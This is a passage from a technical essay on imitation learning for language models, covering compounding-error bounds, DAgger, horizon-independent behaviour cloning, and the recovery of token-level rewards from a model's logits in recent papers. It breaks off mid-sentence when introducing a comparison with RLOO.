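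Until the clone's first slip, it passes through the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first slip comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the clone is in unfamiliar states and $\epsilon$ puts no limit on its mistakes, but it can lose at most 1 on each of the $H - t + 1$ steps from $t$ onward. Writing $C$ for expected total cost, we get

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^\star) \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t\, (H - t + 1) \le H \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon_t = \epsilon H^2.$$

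The policy can make an error at any of the $H$ steps, and each error can spoil up to $H$ steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the first sum is $\epsilon H(H+1)/2$, about half the final bound.

Take $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$. If one slip spoils everything after it, step $t$ is wrong with probability $1 - 0.999^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9. If the policy corrects each slip at once and keeps the same error rate, the expected number is 0.1. The gap widens with length:

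| Steps | Wrong steps if each slip is corrected at once | Wrong steps if one slip spoils the rest | Bound $\epsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show quadratic growth. They cite a sequence-prediction example from 2006 by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes is

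$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula applies when each mistake flips all later outputs until another mistake flips them back, for example when a model has to keep repeating the previous bit. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, it gives 4.7 wrong outputs.

According to Rohatgi and colleagues, some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction. The arithmetic above supports this only if the model can't correct its errors and its error rate stays the same as sequences get longer, and both assumptions can be wrong.

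### Expert labels on the learner's own states

The harm from a wrong action depends partly on the task. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A typo has a small $u$ because a competent writer can continue after it. If a wrong action makes the task impossible, $u$ can be as large as $H$.

A cloned policy can still fail when $u$ is small, because the expert may know how to recover but never demonstrate it. Ross and colleagues cloned a planning algorithm that plays Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one. The clone often got stuck there, and more demonstrations didn't improve its performance.

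Their remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. Then it runs that policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains, and repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a weak policy doesn't spend the whole round in states that a better one would never reach.

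Of the three choices in a training method, DAgger changes only where the prefixes come from. The learner still imitates the expert one action at a time, and each action gets no credit for its later consequences.

To see why this can make the cost linear in $H$, imagine running the learner for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. With $t = 0$ this is the expert's policy, and with $t = H$ it is the learner's. Each increase of $t$ by one replaces a single expert action with a learner action, in a state that the learner reached. The replacement matters only if the two disagree there, and then it costs at most $u$. Adding up all $H$ replacements gives

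$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^\star) \le u H \tilde\epsilon,$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the learner's average error rate in its own states. With $u = 1$, $H = 100$ and $\tilde\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.1, the lower figure in the worked example. Behaviour cloning only controls the error rate in the expert's states, $\epsilon$, and $\tilde\epsilon$ may be much larger.

Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uH$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. It can be larger than $\epsilon$, because one policy has to fit the states the learner reaches by mistake as well as those the expert visits. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, and a neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its parameters.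 If $u$ is close to $H$, the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

In the experiments, DAgger's advantage was largest where the policy's actions most affected what it saw next. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. More laps of human driving didn't reduce falls, because most of the laps were very similar and showed no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round and produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds. A policy trained with an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies from successive rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the policy trained with DAgger's best setting travelled 3,030 units on average.

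The last experiment is closer to language modelling. A classifier read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous prediction to help with the next letter. Without the previous letter, it got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter (teacher forcing) raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because each letter's image contains most of the information, which limits the damage from a wrong previous letter. A language model has no such image to use when it generates a long response.

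Applying DAgger to text requires an expert who can say what should come next in a response the model has partly written. People are slow at this, but a teacher model can score the model's tokens quickly.

### Measuring error on whole responses

The quadratic bound takes the per-step error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, starts instead from a number of complete demonstrations, $n$, and asks how good the cloned policy will be. They study behaviour cloning with cross-entropy, which they call the log loss. Since this is maximum likelihood for whole sequences, they measure error on whole sequences too, using the squared Hellinger distance:

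$$D^2_{\mathrm{H}}(P, Q) = \sum_y \left( \sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)} \right)^2.$$

This squared distance is 0 when two distributions agree and 2 when they don't overlap. Unlike forward KL, it stays finite when the model gives zero probability to something the expert does. For the single prefix in the three-token example, it is 0.022 between the model and the data.

The measure is easiest to interpret when the expert has one fixed response to each prompt. If the model reproduces that response with probability $p$, the squared distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{p}$. This is between $1 - p$ and $2(1 - p)$, where $1 - p$ is the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the response.

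Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, and suppose that the total reward for a response is between 0 and $R$. Write $J$ for expected total reward, so that $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$ is the clone's shortfall compared with the expert, called its regret. If $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert, and the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

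$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$H$ does not appear in this bound. With a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations, an outcome reward of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the regret is at most 0.14, whether responses have 100 tokens or 100,000. (Real networks have infinitely many possible parameter settings, and a measure of the complexity of the class then replaces $\log|\Pi|$.)

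The bound stays the same as responses get longer only if neither $R$ nor $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$. With an outcome reward, $R$ does not grow. $\log|\Pi|$ plausibly does not grow either when the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If the learner had a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would be proportional to $H$.

The probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once in a run is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The proof can therefore bound this probability on the expert's states and apply the same bound to the learner's. The learner loses reward relative to the expert only in runs with a disagreement, and at most $R$ in each, so its regret is at most $R$ times this probability.

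The quadratic bound, $\epsilon H^2$, follows the same reasoning with a cruder estimate. One factor of $H$ is the most a run can lose, $R$, when each step can lose up to 1. The remaining $\epsilon H$ is an upper limit on the probability of a slip. In the worked example, $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.001 as $H$ went from 10 to 1,000, and the share of runs with a slip rose from 1% to 63%.

Under Foster, Block and Misra's assumptions, the limit on the share of runs containing a slip depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. If slips occur independently, the per-step error rate must fall roughly in proportion to $1/H$, where $H$ is the run length, to stay within that limit. If slips cluster in a few runs, the average rate can stay the same while most runs contain none. The old and new results are compatible because the quadratic bound holds for any policy with a given per-step error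 rate, however it was trained, while the new one applies to a policy trained on $n$ full demonstrations from an expert that the model class can represent.

### What length still costs

If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = H$ and length matters again. The table gives the rates for deterministic experts, omitting constants. $\Pi_h$ is the set of policies available at a single step.

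| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at most 1 | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H \log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert / n$ |
| Up to 1 per step | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / n$ | $H^2 \log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert / n$ |

With shared parameters, plain behaviour cloning achieves the linear growth that previously seemed to require DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general, even with online access to the expert and when a single wrong action reduces total reward by at most 1. Their counterexample has a starting state that occurs only about once in $n$ runs. The learner may never see this state in training, and if it guesses the wrong action there, it can lose reward at all $H$ steps.

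Most text comes from experts who are not deterministic. Two runs of the same writer would differ, so a disagreement with the data isn't necessarily a mistake and the probability of disagreement is no longer a useful measure. The Hellinger distance still is, but the guarantee is weaker:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \log n\, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

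The symbol $\lesssim$ means that constant factors are left out. The term $\sigma^2$ is the sum over steps of the expert's average squared advantage, and it measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. In the two-token task, where the expert succeeds 55% of the time, the opening contributes 0.0525 and the answer 0.195, for a total of 0.2475, which is the variance of the final score. Adding a thousand tokens that don't affect the score would not change $\sigma^2$.

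In general $\sigma^2$ is at most $R^2$, so for an outcome reward this bound doesn't grow with length either. But the leading term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With rewards at every step, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $H^2$. Bringing the total regret below a fixed level can then take a number of demonstrations proportional to $H^2$, with or without online access. If no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant, a number proportional to $H$ is enough.

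Online expert labels still help in some cases. With a separate policy for each step and a deterministic expert, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces $R$ in the bound with $u$, which can be much smaller. Online labels can also help when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but mistakes are easy to fix. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* constructs a two-step task in which half of $N$ opening moves are good, and the expert picks a good one at random. Any second move succeeds after a good opening, but only one of two moves succeeds after a bad one.

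The expert never opens badly, so its demonstrations never include the recovery move. A learner that relies on them has to learn which openings are good, which takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $N$. A learner that can query the expert can open at random, reach the bad state about half the time, and ask for the recovery move there. Seven attempts are enough to reach that state with probability above 99%, however large $N$ is. The online labels help here because the recovery is simpler to learn than the opening. The task is only two steps long, so the benefit doesn't come from a long horizon.

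DAgger isn't guaranteed to find such useful states. In another of the paper's constructions, one state would reveal the expert's whole policy, but neither the expert nor any candidate policy ever goes there, so DAgger doesn't find it. A learner that deliberately explores can. Methods that recover a reward from demonstrations and then practise in the environment may also need fewer demonstrations in some settings.

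### Experiments with longer sequences

Foster, Block and Misra used four tasks to test the effect of horizon length. In each, they trained an expert network or took an existing one, recorded its behaviour, and trained a freshly initialised network of the same architecture to imitate it. Using the same architecture guaranteed that the imitator could represent the expert. They also rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

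In Walker2d, from the MuJoCo physics simulator, a stick figure earns reward for walking to the right. Beamrider is an Atari game about shooting enemies. In Car, the player steers around obstacles to reach a goal after $H$ moves. In Dyck, the language task, a small six-layer GPT-2-style transformer is given a string of open brackets of three kinds and has to close them in the right order with $H$ more symbols. It scores 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise.

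| Task | Horizons | Demonstrations | Regret as the horizon grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 50 to 500 | 5 to 500 | Roughly constant |
| Beamrider | 50 to 300 | 5 to 200 | Slightly lower |
| Car | 10 to 40 | Up to 20,000 | Slightly higher |
| Dyck | 10 to 40 | Up to 10,000 | Higher |

In Walker2d and Beamrider, a longer run repeats the same task. A policy that walks for 50 steps can also walk for 500, and longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same behavior. This extra data may explain the lower regret in Beamrider.

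Closing 40 brackets is harder than closing 10, so the expert has to be more complex. As a rough measure of complexity, the team took the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices. This measure grew with $H$ much more in Dyck than in Car, which matches the pattern in the regret. The evidence is indirect because it relies on a proxy, and it covers only two tasks. Still, it raises the important question of whether a longer response from a language model is a harder task or more of the same one. A longer proof is probably harder to write, just as a longer Dyck sequence is harder to complete.

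The experiments give less support to the claim that the log loss itself is responsible, because the team repeated the training with squared error on Walker2d and Car and got similar results. In Walker2d with 500 steps and 500 demonstrations, policies with a lower whole-sequence Hellinger distance from the expert reliably earned more reward, while the squared-error validation loss predicted reward less well.

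### When the model can't represent the expert

All four experiments satisfied the assumption that the model class contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues study misspecification, the case where it doesn't. They compare the trained model with the best one in the class. In some problems, the best model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but next-token prediction produces a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant maximum. More data doesn't help, because the worse model has lower expected cross-entropy.

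Suppose the class contains only two models. The "patchy" model matches the expert exactly on 99.9% of prompts, but on the rest it gives each of the expert's tokens a hundredth of the probability the expert gives it. This adds 4.6 nats per token to the cross-entropy on those prompts, or 0.0046 nats per token averaged over all prompts. The "blurred" model is slightly wrong everywhere, which adds 0.004 nats per token. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore selects the blurred model at any sequence length.

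For whole responses, this is often the wrong choice. The patchy model is wrong on only one prompt in a thousand, so its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 2. The blurred model's small errors accumulate, so its distance grows from about 0.02 for 10-token responses to about 1.26 for 1,000-token ones.

The blurred model's responses may still be good, since a large distance could reflect harmless differences in wording. The distance limits how much worse the model can do under *any* bounded reward, so the drop in reward on a particular task may be much smaller.

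Rohatgi and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can fall short of the best model by a factor of roughly $H \log W$, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and the model's. For distillation, they suggest mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's inside the logarithm. This limits the penalty for any one token and removes the dependence on $W$, but the factor of $H$ remains.

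The data contain enough information to do better. A statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator compares candidate models on whole responses, using a bounded function of the ratio of their probabilities so that a few disastrous responses can't dominate the comparison. Its shortfall factor is a constant that doesn't depend on response length. But the method has to test each candidate against the strongest alternative in the class, which is impractical for neural networks.

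No method that adds up token-by-token losses can avoid the factor of $H$ in the worst case, even with complete knowledge of the expert. The limit also applies to some interactive methods, so asking the expert for more labels isn't a general solution. The proof of this broader limit uses a problem in which the best model's error is only $2^{-H}$, so its practical importance is unclear. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for simplified language models with fixed features can make the factor grow more slowly than every positive power of $H$.

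Large language models satisfy some of the conditions for horizon-independent cloning. They share parameters across positions, and many of their tasks have a bounded outcome reward. The assumption that the model class contains the expert is much less plausible. Rohatgi and colleagues note that it may fail when a model of limited capacity is trained on the full range of internet text, or when a small student is trained to imitate a stronger teacher. The theory also assumes that prompts in use follow the training distribution and that training finds the best-fitting parameters. Developers can guarantee neither.

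Foster, Block and Misra expect that the error growth observed in practice comes from problems with architecture, data and optimisation rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. This is consistent with the results on misspecification, because a limited architecture can leave the expert outside the model class. The theorems don't determine how much of the possible factor of $H$ appears in a real model's long outputs. Measuring that would require a task whose difficulty stays constant as the length increases, which is true of Walker2d but not of most writing tasks.

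## Recovering token rewards from a trained imitator

A cloned policy has expert examples only at prefixes the expert reached, but a reward could guide it at any prefix. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and a developer can then use that reward for further training. For a language model, the developer can calculate the reward from the logits alone.

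The recovered reward stays fixed once training has finished, and it can score any text. It differs from the implicit reward $1/\pi$, which describes a single gradient step and changes at the next one.

### Reading a reward off the logits

The expert in the two-token task opens with A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time. If the expert maximised reward alone, this mix could be optimal only if both openings were equally good. Inverse reinforcement learning for language models therefore usually assumes that the expert maximises the sum of reward and entropy over the whole response.

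Let $V(s)$ be the most reward plus entropy that any policy can expect from prefix $s$ onward, with $V = 0$ once the response has ended. Let $Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$. These are "soft" versions of the usual value functions because they include entropy. At each prefix, the best policy maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a) + H(\pi)$, and the solution is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

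The formula for $\pi$ is the softmax that a language model applies to its logits. We can therefore treat the logits as soft Q-values and $V$ as the log of their summed exponentials. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi = Q - V$, so the reward is

$$r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}).$$

When we add up the rewards in a response, every $V$ cancels except the one at the prompt:

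$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. The recovered reward therefore ranks responses by their probability under the model. For a perfect imitator in the two-token task, with $V(x)$ set to zero, the totals are:

| Response | Expert's frequency | Recovered reward | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | 0.27 | −1.31 | 1 |
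| A, wrong answer | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0 |
| B, right answer | 0.28 | −1.27 | 1 |
| B, wrong answer | 0.42 | −0.87 | 0 |

A wrong answer gets the highest reward because it is the expert's most common single response. The expert is right 55% of the time, but the correct responses are split between two methods.

### Potential-based shaping

The $V$ terms are an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. This method adds $F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $F$ is any function of the prefix that is zero at the end of a response. From prefix $s_t$ onward, the additions sum to $-F(s_t)$ whatever the model writes next, so every continuation's return changes by the same amount and the best action stays the same. In a policy gradient, this $-F(s_t)$ term acts as a baseline.

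With $F = V$, shaping turns the recovered reward $r$ into $\log \pi$, so a developer can leave out $V$ and use the log-probabilities as token rewards. This works only if credit extends to the end of the response. With a one-token horizon, the return leaves out the later shaping terms that would cancel the earlier ones, so $r$ and $\log \pi$ give different training signals.

Shaping also means that the reward on an individual token is partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix raises $V$ there by that number but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the cross-entropy loss can't determine it. In the two-token task, if $V$ is zero everywhere, opening with A has a reward of −1.20 and the right answer after it has a reward of −0.11. If we add 2 to both logits after A, these rewards become −3.20 and +1.89. The total is still −1.31 and the policy is identical, but 2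 units of reward have moved from the first token to the second.

### Why demonstrations don't determine the reward

Even if we settle on a rule for $F$, other ambiguities remain, including the scale of the rewards. An expert with rewards twice as large and twice as much weight on entropy would behave exactly the same.

The model's output doesn't determine the horizon either. For any discount factor $\gamma$, the reward $Q(s_t, a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ makes the same policy optimal at that discount factor. The reward is the logit when $\gamma = 0$, and the model is optimal for one-token episodes, while at $\gamma = 1$ the same model is optimal for the total reward over the whole response.

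The most serious ambiguity is between preference and error. The expert in the two-token task might want right answers but not know that A is the better method. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's choices are optimal apart from the entropy term, so it attributes frequent use of B to a preference for B. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because an expert who prefers B and one who uses it by mistake would produce the same ones.

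Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't determine the true reward, so they instead bound the error in comparisons between two responses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the expert's and the clone's log-probabilities at any prefix and token, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on entropy. If the probability that a person prefers one response depends on the difference in reward in the standard way, the probability computed from the recovered reward is off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. But the theorem assumes that the expert is optimal for the true reward, so it doesn't cover experts who make mistakes.

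### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that supervised fine-tuning is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They start from the maximum-entropy version, which looks for a reward that separates the expert from the best competing policy:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - H(\pi) \Big\}.$$

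For a given reward, the strongest competitor is the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, and its total is $V(x)$. That leaves the expert's expected reward minus $V(x)$. IQ-Learn, a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues, then searches over Q-values instead of rewards. Substituting $r = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(x)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

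The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that supervised fine-tuning maximises. The derivation requires $\gamma = 1$ and no penalty on the size of the reward. *Generalist Reward Models* derived the same result a few months earlier and applied it to pretraining as well. Unlike the one-token policy-gradient identity, this result shows that the objectives are equal, not only their gradients.

The equivalence is still a change of variables, though. Any softmax policy, including that of an untrained network, is optimal for the reward defined by its own logits. The equivalence therefore shows that fitting the expert's probabilities and fitting a reward of this kind are the same problem, but not that fine-tuning recovers the expert's goal.

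Li, Vu and colleagues also give a stability theorem, in which the error in the reward is at most the error in the policy divided by $\mu$, where $\mu$ measures the curvature of a penalty on the reward. But the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without such a penalty, and then $\mu$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

Putting a penalty back gives a method that differs from ordinary fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had tested this at Google DeepMind on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises

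$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lambda \big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)^2 - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The squared expression is the recovered reward, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain cross-entropy. The prefixes still come from the data, so the method changes the loss without generating any text.

With T5 models, the method slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and made the outputs noticeably more varied. Adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy was a much worse way to increase variety, because stronger bonuses sharply reduced performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried adversarial imitation, in which a second network learns to tell the model's text from the data. Adversarial training had to start from a model already trained with cross-entropy and was very hard to stabilise on the PaLM 2 models.

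The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. With one demonstration per prompt, a completely flexible model could reduce the penalty to zero by shifting its logits at each prefix, without changing any probability. The penalty must therefore help because a real network can't set each shift independently.

### What reinforcement learning on the recovered reward can change

Suppose we recover the reward from an imitator $\hat\pi$ and then train a new policy on it with the same weight on entropy. Apart from the constant $V(x)$, the objective is the average of $\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$ plus the policy's entropy. As in the one-token case with an entropy bonus, this equals minus the reverse KL divergence from $\hat\pi$, so maximizing it returns the original imitator. Training on the model's own prefixes doesn't change this. If the policy begins as a copy of $\hat\pi$, their log-probabilities are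 equal for every token at every prefix, so the expected update is zero.

Any improvement must therefore come from something else, such as a different weight on entropy, a baseline that alters the reward, or new information about good and bad responses. New samples can supply that information if the developer refits the reward on them.

With an entropy weight of $\tau$, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\hat\pi(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$. Lowering $\tau$ below 1 sharpens the distribution as a lower sampling temperature does, but it acts on whole responses instead of separate tokens. In the two-token task, $\tau = 0.5$ lowers the success rate from 55% to 46%. In the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, the policy always opens with B and gives the wrong answer. If the expert's most common response were correct, the success rate would instead approach 100%.

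### Dropping the entropy term

*Generalist Reward Models* calls the recovered reward the "endogenous reward". Its main theorem concerns a policy trained on this reward without an entropy term. The theorem bounds the clone's regret by a multiple of $H^2 \varepsilon$ and the new policy's regret by a multiple of $H \varepsilon$. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning removes the compounding errors of imitation.

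For any response, the true and recovered total rewards differ by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon$, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. The new policy maximises the recovered reward, so it scores at least as well as the expert on that reward. It can therefore fall short of the expert on the true reward by at most $2\alpha H \varepsilon$, which is the linear bound.

The theorem compares two upper bounds, and the clone's bound is loose, so the result doesn't establish that the clone is worse. If no log-probability is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence at each prefix is at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. The divergence over a whole response is then at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$, which limits the clone's regret to $H^{1.5}\varepsilon/2$ when each step's reward is between 0 and 1. A small $\varepsilon$ is also a demanding requirement, because $\varepsilon$ covers the worst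 token at any prefix, including prefixes that never appear in the data, while cross-entropy training only controls an average over the data.

When $\varepsilon = 0$, the clone is identical to the expert, so the improvement cannot come from removing compounding errors. It comes from the new policy always producing the expert's most probable response. In the two-token task, this raises the average recovered reward from −1.18 to −0.87 but reduces the success rate from 55% to zero. The theorem guarantees performance only on a reward defined by assuming that the expert's habits are optimal.

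In one of two tests, Li, Xu and colleagues used the reward to choose the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Computed from the log-probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same model to act as a judge and 70.1% for the best of four specially trained reward models. Its accuracy was very high on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but close to chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). Qwen's developers had already tuned the model on preference data, so these results don't show that next-token prediction alone produces a good judge.

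The reward also changes with the prompt. When prompted to favour the preferences of one field, such as business or entertainment, the judge did best on comparisons from that field. This held for all four fields tested. It follows from the formula, because the log-probability of a response depends on the text before it.

In the other test, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The largest gain was on Minerva Math, from 12.1% to 22.8%, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition, from 19.0% to 20.4%. In an example from the paper, the original model rambled and began writing Python code, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution.

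Sharpening could produce this pattern without any new knowledge. Training used a KL penalty of weight 0.01 to keep the policy near the original. If the reward isn't rescaled, the optimum under that penalty makes each response's probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power of 101. Training wouldn't get that far, but it would push the model towards its most probable solutions. The reported comparison samples the base model at a temperature of 0.6, and a lower temperature would make it a more informative control.

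The paper also proves that a second round can't help, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from the first. It warns that the method could amplify biases in the original model by rewarding whatever that model already considers likely.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

A practical flaw of the log-probability reward is that training on it can teach the model to stop early. A token's reward is never above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. For example, if a model gives a 1% chance to ending immediately, an empty response has a total reward of −4.6. A 100-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a total of −69.

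*Beyond Imitation* deals with this by subtracting the log-probability under an earlier version of the model. The token reward becomes

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the fine-tuned model, generates responses to the same prompts, and credits each token with the sum of $\hat r$ from that token to the end.

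The checkpoint's log-probability depends on the chosen token, so subtracting it changes the objective rather than only reducing variance as a baseline would. The new reward is positive for tokens that became more probable in the second half of fine-tuning and negative for those that became less probable, so maximising it continues the change that fine-tuning was already making.

Suppose the halfway model opens with A 40% of the time and the finished model 30%. The reward is −0.29 for A and +0.15 for B. If a KL penalty of weight 1 holds the policy near the finished model, the optimal policy opens with A only 22% of the time, which overshoots the expert's 30%. Li, Vu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.00001 in their experiments, so the main limit on overshooting was how long and how fast they trained.

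They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a collection of instructions with responses written by language models. For three sets of test prompts (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA), GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of its fine-tuned starting point. The table gives the win rate averaged over the three sets, where 50 means no improvement:

| Model | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Same reward, all given at the end | $V$ terms kept | No checkpoint |
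|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 59.7 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.3 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.1 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 49.2 |

On the fourth evaluation, MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the full method added between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

The last column gives the results without the checkpoint, where the reward is the one that the theory recovers from fine-tuning. Training on this reward made all four models worse on average, so the gains depend on the changed objective. This is consistent with *Generalist Reward Models*, where a similar reward without a checkpoint did help. Sharpening is useful for a mathematics problem, which has a definite answer that the model may already favour, but a preference for short, probable text is a poor guide to answering open-ended instructions.

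Giving the whole reward at the end of the response should produce the same expected gradient as the full method, because a token can't affect the rewards that came before it. Only the variance should differ. The full method scored 1 to 3 points higher on three models and 12 points higher on Mistral, so credit assignment can matter even when the objective stays the same.

The results with the $V$ terms are harder to explain. The paper's formula for that reward has no checkpoint term, so by the shaping argument it should have the same expected gradient as the reward in the last column. Yet it scored 10 to 12 points higher. The actual runs may have included the checkpoint term, or the $V$ terms may not have canceled. They cancel only if $V$ is zero at the end of the response, and cross-entropy training doesn't make it zero.

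The paper gives an example of the reward locating a mistake. The correct solution to a question about overtime pay multiplies by 1.2. Changing this to 2.2 lowered the reward on the wrong digit and had little effect elsewhere. The example is encouraging, but the wrong digit was also improbable.

The paper's guarantee of "safe improvement" is too weak to settle the question. If the proxy reward $\hat r$ rises by $m$, the true reward $r$ rises by at least $m - 2H\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens and $\|r - \hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any token. For a 500-token response and a proxy gain of 10, this guarantees an improvement only if every token's reward is wrong by less than 0.01, which nobody could check because demonstrations don't determine $r$.

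### Learning a separate reward from experts and failures

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to give token-level rewards instead of computing them from the imitator. The expert data consist of four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. Training alternates between the reward network and the policy. The reward network learns to give expert solutions a higher average token reward than the current policy's solutions, and the policy learns to increase the reward it receives.

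This avoids the circular result because the policy isn't already optimal for the reward. The expert is a much stronger model, and the reward network learns from the policy's own samples how the two differ. *rePIRL* also adds the policy's correct solutions to the expert data, so only failed attempts serve as negative examples. Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that this greatly improved stability. The policy's reward combines the learned reward, weighted at 0.05 or 0.1, with a score of 1 for a correct answer.

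The natural comparison is with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that uses each response's siblings as its baseline, trained on the correctness score alone:

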